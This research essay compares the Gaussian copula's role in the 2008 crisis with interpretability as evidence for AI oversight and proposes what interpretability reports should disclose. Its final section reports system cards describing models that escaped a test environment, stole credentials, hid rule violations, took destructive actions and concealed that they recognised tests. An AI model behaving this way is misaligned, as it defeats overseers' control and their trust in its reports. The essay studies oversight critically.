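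A copula joins separate probabilities into one joint probability. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, treated a company's default like a death and applied the same method to the time until it happened. For two companies, let *F*₁(*t*) be the probability that the first defaults by time *t*, and *F*₂(*t*) the same for the second. The Gaussian copula then gives:

probability that both default by time *t* = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(*F*₁(*t*)), Φ⁻¹(*F*₂(*t*)); *ρ*)

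The inner terms turn each company's default probability into a threshold for a hidden score, as in the loan example. Φ₂ is the probability that two normal scores with correlation *ρ* both fall below their thresholds. Li proposed working out each company's default probabilities from market prices, such as its bond prices. An analyst could therefore study each company separately and add the correlation afterwards.

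The alternatives were harder to use. In some models, one default makes others more likely, and *Models for Default Correlation*, a set of university lecture slides, describes these models as intuitive but hard to fit to data. The Gaussian copula was also familiar to anyone who knew CreditMetrics, and ordinary software could run it.

Standard & Poor's introduced a simulation of this kind, CDO Evaluator, in November 2001. It ran 100,000 scenarios in about two and a half minutes on a personal computer. Rating agencies mostly kept using single-period models like CreditMetrics for years afterwards, and Standard & Poor's adopted Li's version only in December 2005.

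### A common language with a known flaw

Traders at investment banks used the copula in reverse. They started from the market price of a tranche and calculated the correlation that would produce it. This "implied correlation" let them compare complicated deals using one number, although they had to assume that every pair of companies in a pool had the same correlation. In *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), one trader compares people who use different models to people speaking different languages.

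The reverse calculation also revealed a flaw. The correlation is a property of the pool, so every tranche of the same pool should give the same figure, but the top tranche always needed a higher correlation than the middle ones. Modellers worked around this by using different correlations for different parts of the same pool, which gave a perfect fit to market prices but contradicted the model's assumptions.

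The modellers, or "quants", knew about the problem. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight of them before the crisis. Of the five who gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, four were critical, including three who had helped to develop it. One said that people called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation". The fifth came closest to defending it but acknowledged that it underestimated extreme events.

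They kept using it largely because of how banks paid traders. A deal might bring in money over ten years, but traders wanted the bank to record the whole expected profit on the first day so that it would count towards that year's bonus. The energy company Enron had recorded such profits indiscriminately, and after it collapsed in 2001, auditors wanted evidence that the profits were real. They accepted correlations calculated from market prices with the standard model. They also wanted to see that the trader had offset the deal's risks, which the bank's risk controllers usually checked with a Gaussian copula.

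This left little room for a better model. One quant explained that a trader who used one would hedge the true risks but appear to be hedging wrongly, and could lose money for years while everyone else set prices with the old model. Every month, a service called Totem asked banks to price hypothetical CDOs and showed each bank how close its prices were to the average. Accountants were content if their own bank was close. J.P. Morgan's quants had developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it for valuations only a year later, because everyone else had.

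### The correlation crisis of 2005

The first serious trouble came two years before the main crisis. Hedge funds had been selling insurance against losses on the lowest tranches of CDOs and buying it on the middle ones. They balanced the amounts so that their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in companies' creditworthiness would cancel out. They were still exposed to problems at one or two companies, which would hurt the lowest tranches and barely affect the middle ones.

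On 5 May 2005, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to "junk". A large hedge fund then seems to have abandoned its position, which moved prices against the other funds and led them to do the same. Several funds and some banks lost heavily. On some days, no correlation value made the standard model match market prices.

Participants disagreed about whether faith in the model was to blame. A banker told the *Financial Times* at the time that people had thought the models "almost infallible", but one of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees said nobody was stupid enough to think such a position was free of risk. Modelling practice hardly changed even after the formula's part in the losses became public knowledge. According to The Rumpus' *copula mori* (2009), the *Wall Street Journal* ran a story in 2005 headlined "How a Formula Ignited Market That Burned Some Big Investors".

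### Mortgage pools and the losses of 2007–08

The worst losses came from a different kind of CDO, built from other asset-backed securities. These made up only 3% of new CDOs in 1997–99 but became a large business after 2001. Banks first pooled mortgages and divided the pools into tranches. They then gathered middle tranches from many pools into a new pool, a mortgage CDO, and divided that into tranches too.

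Rating agencies assessed these investments in two steps. One group rated the mortgage securities, and another rated the CDO by slightly adapting the methods it already used for company debt. Standard & Poor's used a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same kind of mortgage, as it did for companies in one industry. The agencies had little data on these correlations and relied mainly on judgement.

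An invented example shows why 0.3 could be far too low. Suppose that 100 large mortgage pools, each with *p* = 5% and *ρ* = 0.1, all depend on the same national housing market. In each pool, a middle tranche bears the losses between 15% and 20%, and it takes a loss in about 1.8% of years. Good and bad luck among individual borrowers averages out within each pool, so only the housing market determines the pool's losses, and all 100 middle tranches take losses in the same years.

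A new CDO buys all 100 middle tranches. Its own top tranche, which bears losses above 30%, would take a loss about once in 88 years. Suppose an analyst treats the middle tranches as if they were company bonds, with a default probability of 1.8% and a correlation of 0.3. The analyst would expect a loss on the top tranche only about once in 790 years, even after assuming that any middle tranche that takes a loss loses its full value.

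The agencies also underestimated defaults. Their records of subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) went back only to the 1990s and covered a period when house prices rose almost continuously. Banks learned to exploit the ratings. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees described using software to find the highest-yielding pools that would still produce a large tranche with the top AAA rating. High-yielding securities are usually those investors consider riskiest, so the search tended to pick out risks that the ratings missed.

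When house prices fell, Citigroup lost $34 billion on mortgage CDOs, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. The traders who had used the copula most heavily, on CDOs of company debt, also lost money, but usually not enough to endanger a bank. One interviewee described losses of around a billion dollars, and MacKenzie and Spears estimate that it takes losses of $20–50 billion to bring down a global bank.

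During the 2007–08 crisis, the Gaussian copula again failed to match market prices, more often than in 2005, but it remained the standard model after modellers changed one of its assumptions. They had usually set recoveries at 40% of what a failed company owed its creditors. They now let recoveries fall when the economy was bad. In the one-in-a-thousand year with *ρ* = 0.3, a 40% recovery limits the loss to about 31% of the pool, which barely reaches the top tranche. If recoveries fall to 20%, the loss is about 42%.

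### False confidence or incentive

In the popular account, the formula is mostly to blame. Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, calls it "instrumental" in causing the losses and describes it as a brilliant shortcut that everyone adopted while ignoring warnings about its limits. Salmon also points to incentives, noting that the formula was making people a lot of money.

MacKenzie and Spears think Salmon was wrong to focus on Li. The agencies had only partly adopted Li's version by the time of the crisis, and their earlier models would have given similar ratings. In their view, it mattered much more that the agencies rated mortgage CDOs in two separate steps, took default rates from good years, and treated mortgage securities much like company debt. They found no "model dopes", people who accept a model's results without thinking. In *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, the data scientist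 O'Neil (2012) praises MacKenzie and Spears for drawing attention to the pressures on quants inside banks.

For the quants and traders, incentives are clearly a better explanation than false confidence. If false confidence was the main reason they used the model, they should have dropped it or at least relied on it less once they understood its flaws. Little should have changed if the main reason was incentives, and inside the investment banks little did. The trade press discussed the flaws, the 2005 crisis exposed them, and more attractive alternatives appeared later in the decade, but only one fairly small bank in the CDO market is known to have switched.

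The evidence on everyone else is weaker. MacKenzie and Spears conducted only 29 of their 114 interviews before the crisis, and people interviewed afterwards had reason to present themselves as sceptics. Their findings also suggest that some people trusted the ratings too much. A senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs stared blankly when asked which correlation model the firm had used, because it had relied on the rating agencies' analysis. Many investment managers were forbidden to buy low-rated securities, so they had a reason to care about the rating whether or not they believed it.

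The banks' own losses could support either explanation. A bank that was only gaming the ratings would have sold all the dangerous tranches, so keeping them suggests that people there believed they were safe. But a trader whose bonus depended on this year's profits could gain from a position that would later ruin the bank. Goldman Sachs used market prices to estimate defaults on mortgage CDOs and began leaving the market in late 2006. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that this method may partly explain the exit, though lawsuits prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

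The most plausible reading is that incentives kept the model in use among people who knew its flaws, and that its results then gave false confidence to people further away. This complicates the argument's fourth premise, that overseers act on the confidence they feel, because auditors and risk controllers could accept the copula without feeling confident in it. They needed a figure they could defend, and they could defend the copula's figure because everyone else used the model.

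### How far the comparison with interpretability goes

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of the Gaussian copula and interpretability, so this one is only an analogy. It can suggest where problems might arise, but it is not evidence that they will.

Traders used implied correlation to reduce something complicated to a convenient number, and interpretability researchers use explained variance and replacement scores in the same way. But no interpretability measure is as widely accepted as implied correlation was. Researchers use several measures that can give conflicting results for the same model, and they argue openly about what each one means. A single accepted score would make results easier to compare, but it would also make it easier for an auditor to check only whether a developer's score was normal.

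Traders quoted implied correlations without believing in the Gaussian copula behind them. Similarly, two researchers can discuss a feature labelled "Texas" without agreeing on whether features are the basic units of a neural network. The shared language lets them talk to each other, but someone who hears only the label can't tell that they disagree.

The parallel is closer when it comes to good fit, because both methods had enough freedom to fit the data well without having the right structure. The copula could match the price of every tranche because modellers used a different correlation for each one. In the experiments with artificial data, sparse autoencoders reconstructed most of a network's activity while missing most of its true features.

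A good fit to market data from before 2007, or to a model's average behavior on ordinary text, reveals little about rare failures. Those years contained no nationwide fall in house prices that would have tested the ratings, and ordinary text contains few of the strange inputs on which a model might behave dangerously. An overseer who combines several safety checks faces a similar correlation problem. Checks that share a weakness can all miss the same failure, just as mortgages from the same housing market can default together.

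Banks used software to search for risky pools with good ratings. An AI developer could produce a similar result by accident. If the developer kept retraining a model until an inspection tool detected no problems, the final model might be safe, or it might have the kind of problem that the tool cannot detect.

Interpretability researchers can experiment, which gives them a great advantage over the people who modelled CDOs. MacKenzie and Spears report that experiments played no part in the debate about the copula. Nobody could rerun the American housing market with falling prices to see which tranches failed. Researchers can rerun a network with a changed input, remove one of its components, compare it with a random network, or plant a flaw and see whether auditors find it. They used these methods to discover the mistakes about fact storage and matrix multiplication. The advantage is smaller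 for an outside overseer who has no access to the network.

The copula also changed the market it described. Traders who used the same model tended to agree on prices, so for a while its widespread use made it better at predicting those prices. Later, credit ratings based on it helped create huge numbers of investments that failed together. An explanation of a neural network, by contrast, normally doesn't change the network unless developers use the explanation in training.

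Omissions are harder to identify in interpretability than in the Gaussian copula. The copula's lack of tail dependence follows from its mathematics, so anyone could work it out and compare the formula with another copula. Researchers cannot derive from a sparse autoencoder which of a model's features it has missed.

The institutions differ too. Auditors, accountants and rating agencies built the copula into rules and bonuses, which kept it in use after people had lost faith in it. Interpretability does not yet have such a role in decisions about AI models, so researchers can still abandon a method without disrupting much of anyone else's work.

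### Effective challenge

In April 2011, US bank regulators published guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on models. The Federal Reserve's version was known as SR 11-7. According to RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026), insurers, asset managers and financial technology firms also based their own rules on it. A central idea of the guidance was "effective challenge".

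The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, in agreement with the two other main federal bank regulators. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

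The quants who criticised the copula had the expertise but lacked the standing to replace it. The accountants and risk controllers had more power, but they mainly checked whether a bank's prices and methods were close to everyone else's. Such a check can catch a rogue trader but not a mistake that the whole market is making.

Other parts of the new guidance fit the history of the copula. The regulators warn that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk. Rating agencies took that risk when they applied methods for company debt to mortgage securities. The regulators advise banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. They also mention "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess the design of models whose theory is hard to evaluate directly.

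But effective challenge is now a recommendation rather than a requirement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, states in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly.

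In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for those systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework includes a component on internal audit and independent challenge, but *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that it creates no new obligations for banks. The framework does suggest that banks monitor these systems for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.

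## What a report of an interpretability result should state

Experts can challenge an interpretability result only if they know how the researchers reached it and what might be wrong with it. Reports often leave out much of this.

### What current reports leave out

Many papers on networks' internal mechanisms make causal claims, for example that a certain circuit produces a certain behaviour. These claims depend on assumptions, such as that no other route through the network matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checked 30 papers and found none with a section setting out these assumptions.

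Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so their audit can't show how common the omission is across the field. The two people who coded the papers saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue, so they could easily have missed a section in the body of a paper. A smaller audit is better evidence on this point because its one coder searched the main text of ten papers. None had a dedicated section, though six discussed some of their assumptions.

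The coders of the 30 papers gave the same code for how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. One difficulty was deciding whether informal remarks about limitations count as disclosure. Either 19 or 26 of the papers offered a score as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements.

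Some reports also leave out what a reader would need to repeat the work. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reads a piece of research, re-runs its code and works through a checklist. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents wrote 20 of these, half replicating known findings and half addressing open questions. People wrote the other ten, which had public code.

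Of the 30 pieces of research, more than 90% had at least one failure of reproducibility, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that did not match the results. These counts are strict because a piece of research failed an item if it failed in any of three runs of the evaluator. The agents had also fixed many of the coding errors in the AI-written work a few steps after making them.

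The most common failure of coherence was having no error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for the main results. All 20 AI-written pieces and four of the ten human-written ones failed in this way. That is 24 out of 30, or 80%, so this omission alone accounts for the whole headline figure. Some of the other omissions were more serious. One AI agent tested a circuit on only the first 20 examples and did not report that limit. One human project reported tests against attacks, but the code for them was missing.

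The evaluator's agreement with human experts fell from over 80% to about 45% when Bai and colleagues took away its access to the code or its ability to run the code. These figures are rough, because the experts were three of the researchers and only one of them judged each piece. But they suggest that an overseer who receives only the text will struggle to judge the work, however complete the text is. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish their results in a common machine-readable form, so that software can recompute the scores.

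### The claim and what it covers

A report should state the exact claim and label it as descriptive (what the researchers observed), predictive (what will happen with new inputs), or causal (what would change if someone intervened). Without this label, a reader can easily take evidence for one type of claim as evidence for a stronger one.

Suppose a probe can tell from one layer's activity whether a model will refuse a request. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that this shows only that people can read information about refusal from that layer, not that the layer computes the refusal. If researchers change the activity there and the model refuses more often, they have shown that the intervention affects refusals under the conditions they tested. They haven't shown that they have found "the" refusal mechanism, or that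 the effect would hold against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

Joshi and colleagues had language models compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" aren't counted. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere in the papers, so reading past the abstract would not have helped. People checked the models' judgments for only 12 of the 50 papers. The figure measures how easily a reader could read too much into the claims, and the researchers warn against citing it as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

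The report should also identify the model version and the inputs that the researchers used. Otherwise, people may apply the result to a model or a type of input that nobody tested. Some methods need further details. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) has a ten-item checklist for input highlighting that covers which output the scores explain, whether the scores apply to single words or to groups, and what baseline the input is compared with. A word's score can depend on whether the baseline is a blank text or an average one.

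A report should state how much of the network was examined alongside its claim, because readers tend to treat the unexamined part as if researchers had examined it and found nothing. Barez and colleagues recommend including this limit in the claim itself, so a team would write that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that none exists. They also describe a hypothetical safety team that checks the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the model is safer. The team would miss any feature with a harmless-looking label that contributes to deception. A report should therefore also describe how the researchers chose what to examine, and it should list the inputs that the method failed to explain.

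### Baselines, uncertainty and assumptions

The report should state which null baseline the researchers used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, which test different things. A network with random weights shows whether training contributed to the result. Randomising only one part of the network shows whether that part contributed. A partly trained copy can show whether the result appeared early or late in training. If a report mentions only "a random baseline", readers can't tell which of these was tested.

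Uncertainty figures prevent readers from mistaking a lucky result for a stable one, but they must cover the choices that affect the result. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 Small again for circuits that complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John. The study tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published tools, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. Mahale converted each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a developer might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement recorded whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely the circuit was spread.

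Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to late layers. Two competent analysts could therefore have reported contradictory explanations of the same model.

The random seed, which selected the prompts, hardly mattered. The disagreement fell to 73.1% when Mahale compared only combinations with the same seed, and to 59.4% for only those with the same measure for scoring circuits. A team that repeated its analysis with ten seeds and reported the small spread would have made an unstable finding look solid. However, part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the statements disagreed about the layers 27.1% of the time, less often than for random circuits. The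 study also covers only one small model and one task.

When a report states its assumptions, readers can see where a causal claim could fail. Lin and Liu want the abstract to state whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. They want the main text to number the assumptions, give the evidence for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. Researchers would also test each core assumption or name a finding that would count against it. Lin and Liu offer templates for four kinds of method. The table, based on their analysis, shows why a good score can't replace these statements.

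| Method | What researchers usually report | What this leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The answer changes after the patch | Whether the patch works through the network's normal route, and whether other routes matter |
| Editing SAE features | Behaviour changes when they strengthen a feature | Whether the SAE found the network's own units, and whether those split into simpler ones |
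| Distributed alignment search | Swapping activity gives the predicted answers | Whether the search found a real match or a spurious one |
| Probing, then removing the information | Behaviour changes, or stays the same, after the removal | Whether the information was in one place, and whether the removal got all of it |

### Rival explanations, failed attempts and missed problems

If several explanations fit the evidence, a report that gives only one encourages the reader to act on that one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers check whether their evidence supports a single explanation and, if it supports several, report them all.

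A report should include failed attempts because a success is weaker evidence when it is one of many tries. If a team runs independent tests on 20 features that have nothing to do with deception, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass at the usual 5% significance level.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) shows how a paper can report its failures. It lists every prediction the researchers registered and marks each one as passed, failed or unscoreable, which means its test did not meet a validity check. The researchers also named results that would refute seven groups of predictions, and two of those results occurred. Mahale reports that one of the seven methods for finding circuits would not run, and that a rule about circuit size excluded 52.3% of the remaining combinations.

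Finally, the report should state how often the method misses planted problems, because an overseer needs to know this to judge a result that finds no problems. It should describe the planted problems and give the number of models that contained them, how many of those models the method caught, and how many sound models it wrongly flagged.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the results meet. Setting the threshold beforehand makes it possible for the claim to fail. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims need clear criteria for success or failure if people are to test and correct them.

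Mahale committed to an analysis plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Mahale recorded later changes in a dated log, noting whether each decision came before or after seeing the affected result. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis by whether the researchers had registered it in advance, had fixed only a rule for interpreting the result, or were exploring. In one registered test, the threshold was a gain of 8.25 percentage points. The gain was 6.4, and the paper reports the outcome as unclear rather than a smaller success.

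A report should state whether the explanation could have failed each test, because even a threshold fixed in advance can be one that the explanation is bound to meet. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four thresholds for an explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets match. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of removing each component. McCann acknowledges that the explanation was bound to pass three of the four tests on the network it came from, because of how the explanation and the predictions were constructed. It failed the fourth, which compared its behaviour with the network's, with an error 1.74 times the limit. McCann then applied the other three tests to networks from separate training runs, where a pass was not guaranteed, and all three failed. Reporting only that the explanation had passed three out of four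 tests would have badly misled readers.

A report should also explain why each threshold is set where it is. Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds in their evaluation framework may lack a theoretical basis. A sensible threshold depends on the decision the overseer is making. A catch rate of 60% might be enough for a tool that suggests where to look next, but not for one that replaces outside testing.

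### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose a developer's safety team tells a regulator, "We found the model's deception feature and it was inactive." The table shows what a full report of the same work might contain. All the details and numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and type | Descriptive: feature 4,112 stayed below a threshold, fixed in advance, in all 2,000 test conversations. Predictive: on new examples, its activity separates lies told under instruction from honest answers with 84% accuracy (guessing gives 50%). No causal claim. |
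| Model and inputs | The version of 3 March, in English customer-service conversations, without access to tools. |
| Coverage | One layer out of 40. The SAE explains 80% of the variance in that layer. |
| Null baseline | 20 copies of the model with random weights, each with its own SAE. The best feature in each copy had an average accuracy of 68% and never exceeded 73% (*p* = 0.048). |
| Uncertainty | Four of five SAEs with different seeds contained a similar feature, with accuracies of 76–86%. On a second collection of lies, accuracy was 71%. |
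| Assumptions | The model would use this feature for lies of its own as well as for lies under instruction. Nobody has tested this. If it is false, the feature's inactivity means little. |
| Rival explanations | The feature may respond to role play or fiction, which the test examples do not separate from lying. |
| Failed attempts | Strengthening the feature did not make the model lie more. Twelve other candidate features did no better than the random baseline. |
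| Missed problems | The same inspection flagged 12 of 40 models that an outside team had trained to deceive, and 2 of 40 honest ones. |

Almost every word of the original sentence has to change. "The" deception feature becomes "a" deception feature, because one SAE in five did not contain it and nobody has shown that the model has no other deception features. "Deception" becomes "lying under instruction", and even that is doubtful until the team has ruled out role play. The 84% accuracy overstates the effect of training, because untrained networks also achieve 18 of the 34 points above guessing. "Inactive" becomes "below a threshold in 2,000 English conversations".

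The regulator can now calculate how much a clean result should lower the estimated chance that the model is deceptive. Suppose that chance was 10% before the inspection. Out of 1,000 such models, the inspection would pass 70 deceptive ones and 855 honest ones, so a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7.6%. With a sample of just 40 deceptive models, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%, which puts the chance of deception after a clean result between 6% and 9%. A regulator who relied on the original sentence alone might have put it close to zero.

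Unlike the original sentence, the longer version also lets the regulator see that two tests are missing and ask for them. The team could test the feature on fiction that contains no lies, or repeat the inspection on models that deceive without instruction.

### Cost

This may take less work than researchers expect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many baselines need no retraining and that 20 random copies can be enough to give a *p* value below 0.05.

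With 20 copies, though, a result misses the 0.05 threshold if just one copy does as well as the real network, because *p* rises from 1/21 (0.048) to 2/21 (0.095). A team that tested 12 separate claims and divided the threshold by 12 would need at least 239 copies. Researchers also have to repeat their method on every copy. This takes little compute for a probe, but training 20 extra SAEs for a large model could take a great deal. Barez and colleagues admit that the full evaluation they propose might be too expensive for large studies.

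Most of the items take little time to report, because researchers already know which model they studied, what they assumed and which attempts failed. The baseline, the uncertainty and the catch rate take more work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes that researchers who can't follow a recommended practice should estimate how much uncertainty this adds to their claims. Even an entry of "not done" is useful to an overseer, who might otherwise assume that someone had done the work.

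### Exploratory work

Such rules could also stifle exploration, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* seems right to exempt work meant to generate hypotheses. Researchers often find things by exploring without a hypothesis, as they did when descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activity led them to the faulty Russian training data. An exploratory finding becomes dangerous when it is presented to an overseer as if it had been tested. A label such as those in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* would prevent this without discouraging exploration.

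### Formalism and box-ticking

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes its statistical notation as a design tool, though some researchers may see the framework as needless formalism. The paper does not require authors to print the notation, only to be able to say what choices they made.

A more serious risk is that sections on assumptions turn into boilerplate. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this could happen, and they want reviewers to tell real disclosures from perfunctory ones. They also ask for a finding that would count against each assumption, which should help because it is hard to provide one with a stock phrase.

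The bigger gap in their proposal is that it applies only to papers that use causal language, so authors can avoid it by describing their results in other terms. For example, "the feature was inactive" is purely descriptive, but a regulator who reads it will probably conclude that the model isn't deceiving anyone. For oversight, it would be safer to require the full list for any result that a developer submits in support of a decision, however it is worded.

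### Questions with no unique answer

If the evidence does not identify a unique explanation, a report cannot supply one. Researchers also cannot get one by requiring their explanations to answer fewer questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that when at least one explanation answers every question correctly, dropping some of the questions never reduces the number of explanations that fit, and may increase it.

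A report can still list the explanations that remain, and sometimes this is all an overseer needs. In the invented network that writes insecure code, suppose a developer reported that "A alone", "B alone" and "A or B" were equally possible. The developer could disable both neurons, which would work under any of the three explanations, and then test the trigger phrase again.

In other cases, the remaining explanations call for different actions. If one analysis locates a dangerous behaviour in a model's early layers and another locates it in the late layers, a monitor on either set may be in the wrong place. An overseer who knows about both analyses can ask for an experiment to distinguish between them or, if nobody can devise one, base the decision on other evidence.

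## Whether stated limits change what decision-makers believe

Even a complete report helps overseers only if they take in its limits and judge the system differently because of them. People often miss what an explanation leaves out, and warnings only sometimes correct this.

### Conclusions the explanation did not support

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether readers could tell which questions an explanation left unanswered. They showed 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, explanations of models that predict a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful to the model.

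After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement but left the other open, so the right answer for the open one was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | Correct about what it stated | Correct about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of how two measurements affect the prediction | 85% | About 24% |
| Ranking of measurements by importance | 68% | About 20% |
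| Smallest change that would reverse the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a tree or an equation | 50% | About 27% |

(The approximate figures follow from the paper's regression coefficients.) Guessing would give 33%, so people did worse than chance on most of the open statements. They most often read too much into the two explanations they understood best. For example, the chart showed how a person's risk would change with two measurements while the others stayed the same. The researchers had picked those two at random from the measurements that affected the model's predictions, but about three quarters of participants thought they could tell whether the two were the most influential.

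People who understood more of what the explanations stated were not significantly better at recognising what the explanations left open. For the ranking and the model itself, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who correctly drew none.

The results may exaggerate the problem, because people tend to assume that a question has an answer, and some participants may have relied on general knowledge, such as that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes. But an overseer could make a similar mistake by assuming that a network's unexamined layers resemble the examined one. Participants were also never told which conclusions they could not draw, so the study does not show whether a warning would have helped.

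### Warnings and scores

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a warning and two alternatives on 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers showed good and bad advice equally often on the logic questions.

One group saw plain advice. A second saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with red text for the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and a fourth saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating the answer. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

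| Advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

All three changes reduced overreliance, but highlighting and withholding the answer also seem to have made people less likely to follow good advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, which divides the first rate by the second (*p* = .04). None of the changes improved it for the bean jars, under any of three definitions of following advice. Only one of the twelve comparisons was therefore a success, and if the comparisons were independent and none of the changes worked, there would still be about a 46% chance of at least one significant result.

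Participants' confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they had judged the advice correctly. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

The reminder was the same every time, and Bo and colleagues expect that people might learn to ignore it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, found no significant difference between small, bold and banner disclaimers, though the sample was too small to rule one out. When a text had no disclaimer, participants still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for a bold one. This suggests that overseers' own reports are a poor measure of whether a caveat affected them.

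A warning that varies with the quality of the explanation may work better. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to use an AI's explanations to judge its answers about photographs they could not see. Some also saw a score based on what share of the explanation's claims about the photograph a second AI confirmed and how well the explanation ruled out other answers.

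On one of two sets of questions, the score raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4. Random scores did not help in this way, so the benefit came from the information in the score and not just from seeing a number. Each condition had only 30 participants per set of questions, and the figures exclude "unsure" answers.

He and his colleagues then showed the same numbers under different names, such as "AI confidence", and people behaved almost the same way under each name. They seem to have read any score as the chance that the answer was right. That would be dangerous with a score for faithfulness to a network's computation, because a perfectly faithful account of a faulty computation would score highly.

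No experiment seems to have tested how people respond when shown how faithful an explanation is in that sense. They may well need this information, because in interviews before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues found that at least nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses included somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

### Limits in the system cards of 2026

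A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what it found. Several cards from 2026 draw on interpretability or on the model's written reasoning.

Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview includes analyses of the model's internals. *Overview*, part of a set of online notes on the card, reports that earlier versions of the model had escaped from a restricted test environment, stolen credentials and covered up rule violations. It says the internal analyses "confirmed" that features for concealment and strategic manipulation accompanied this behaviour. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, the sparse autoencoder used to find these features covered one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, in a snapshot from the later stage of training.

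"Confirmed" is a strong word for evidence that depends on feature labels from one layer. A feature labelled "concealment" might respond to any text about hiding things. Someone who read only the first set of notes would not learn that the evidence came from a single layer.

The finding does not seem to have determined the release decision. Anthropic restricted access to the model, but *Overview* attributes this to the model's hacking ability. In a separate risk document, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals". However, an automated system did use the features during training to look for signs of deception and similar problems in samples of the model's work, as *Section 4b* of the notes describes.

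In June, Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. The card's summary also discloses that the model often recognised that it was being tested or graded, and did not always say so, which is an important limit on the behavioural tests. The alignment paragraph on Anthropic's launch page mentions neither point. It describes the level of misaligned behaviour as low and refers readers to the card for details.

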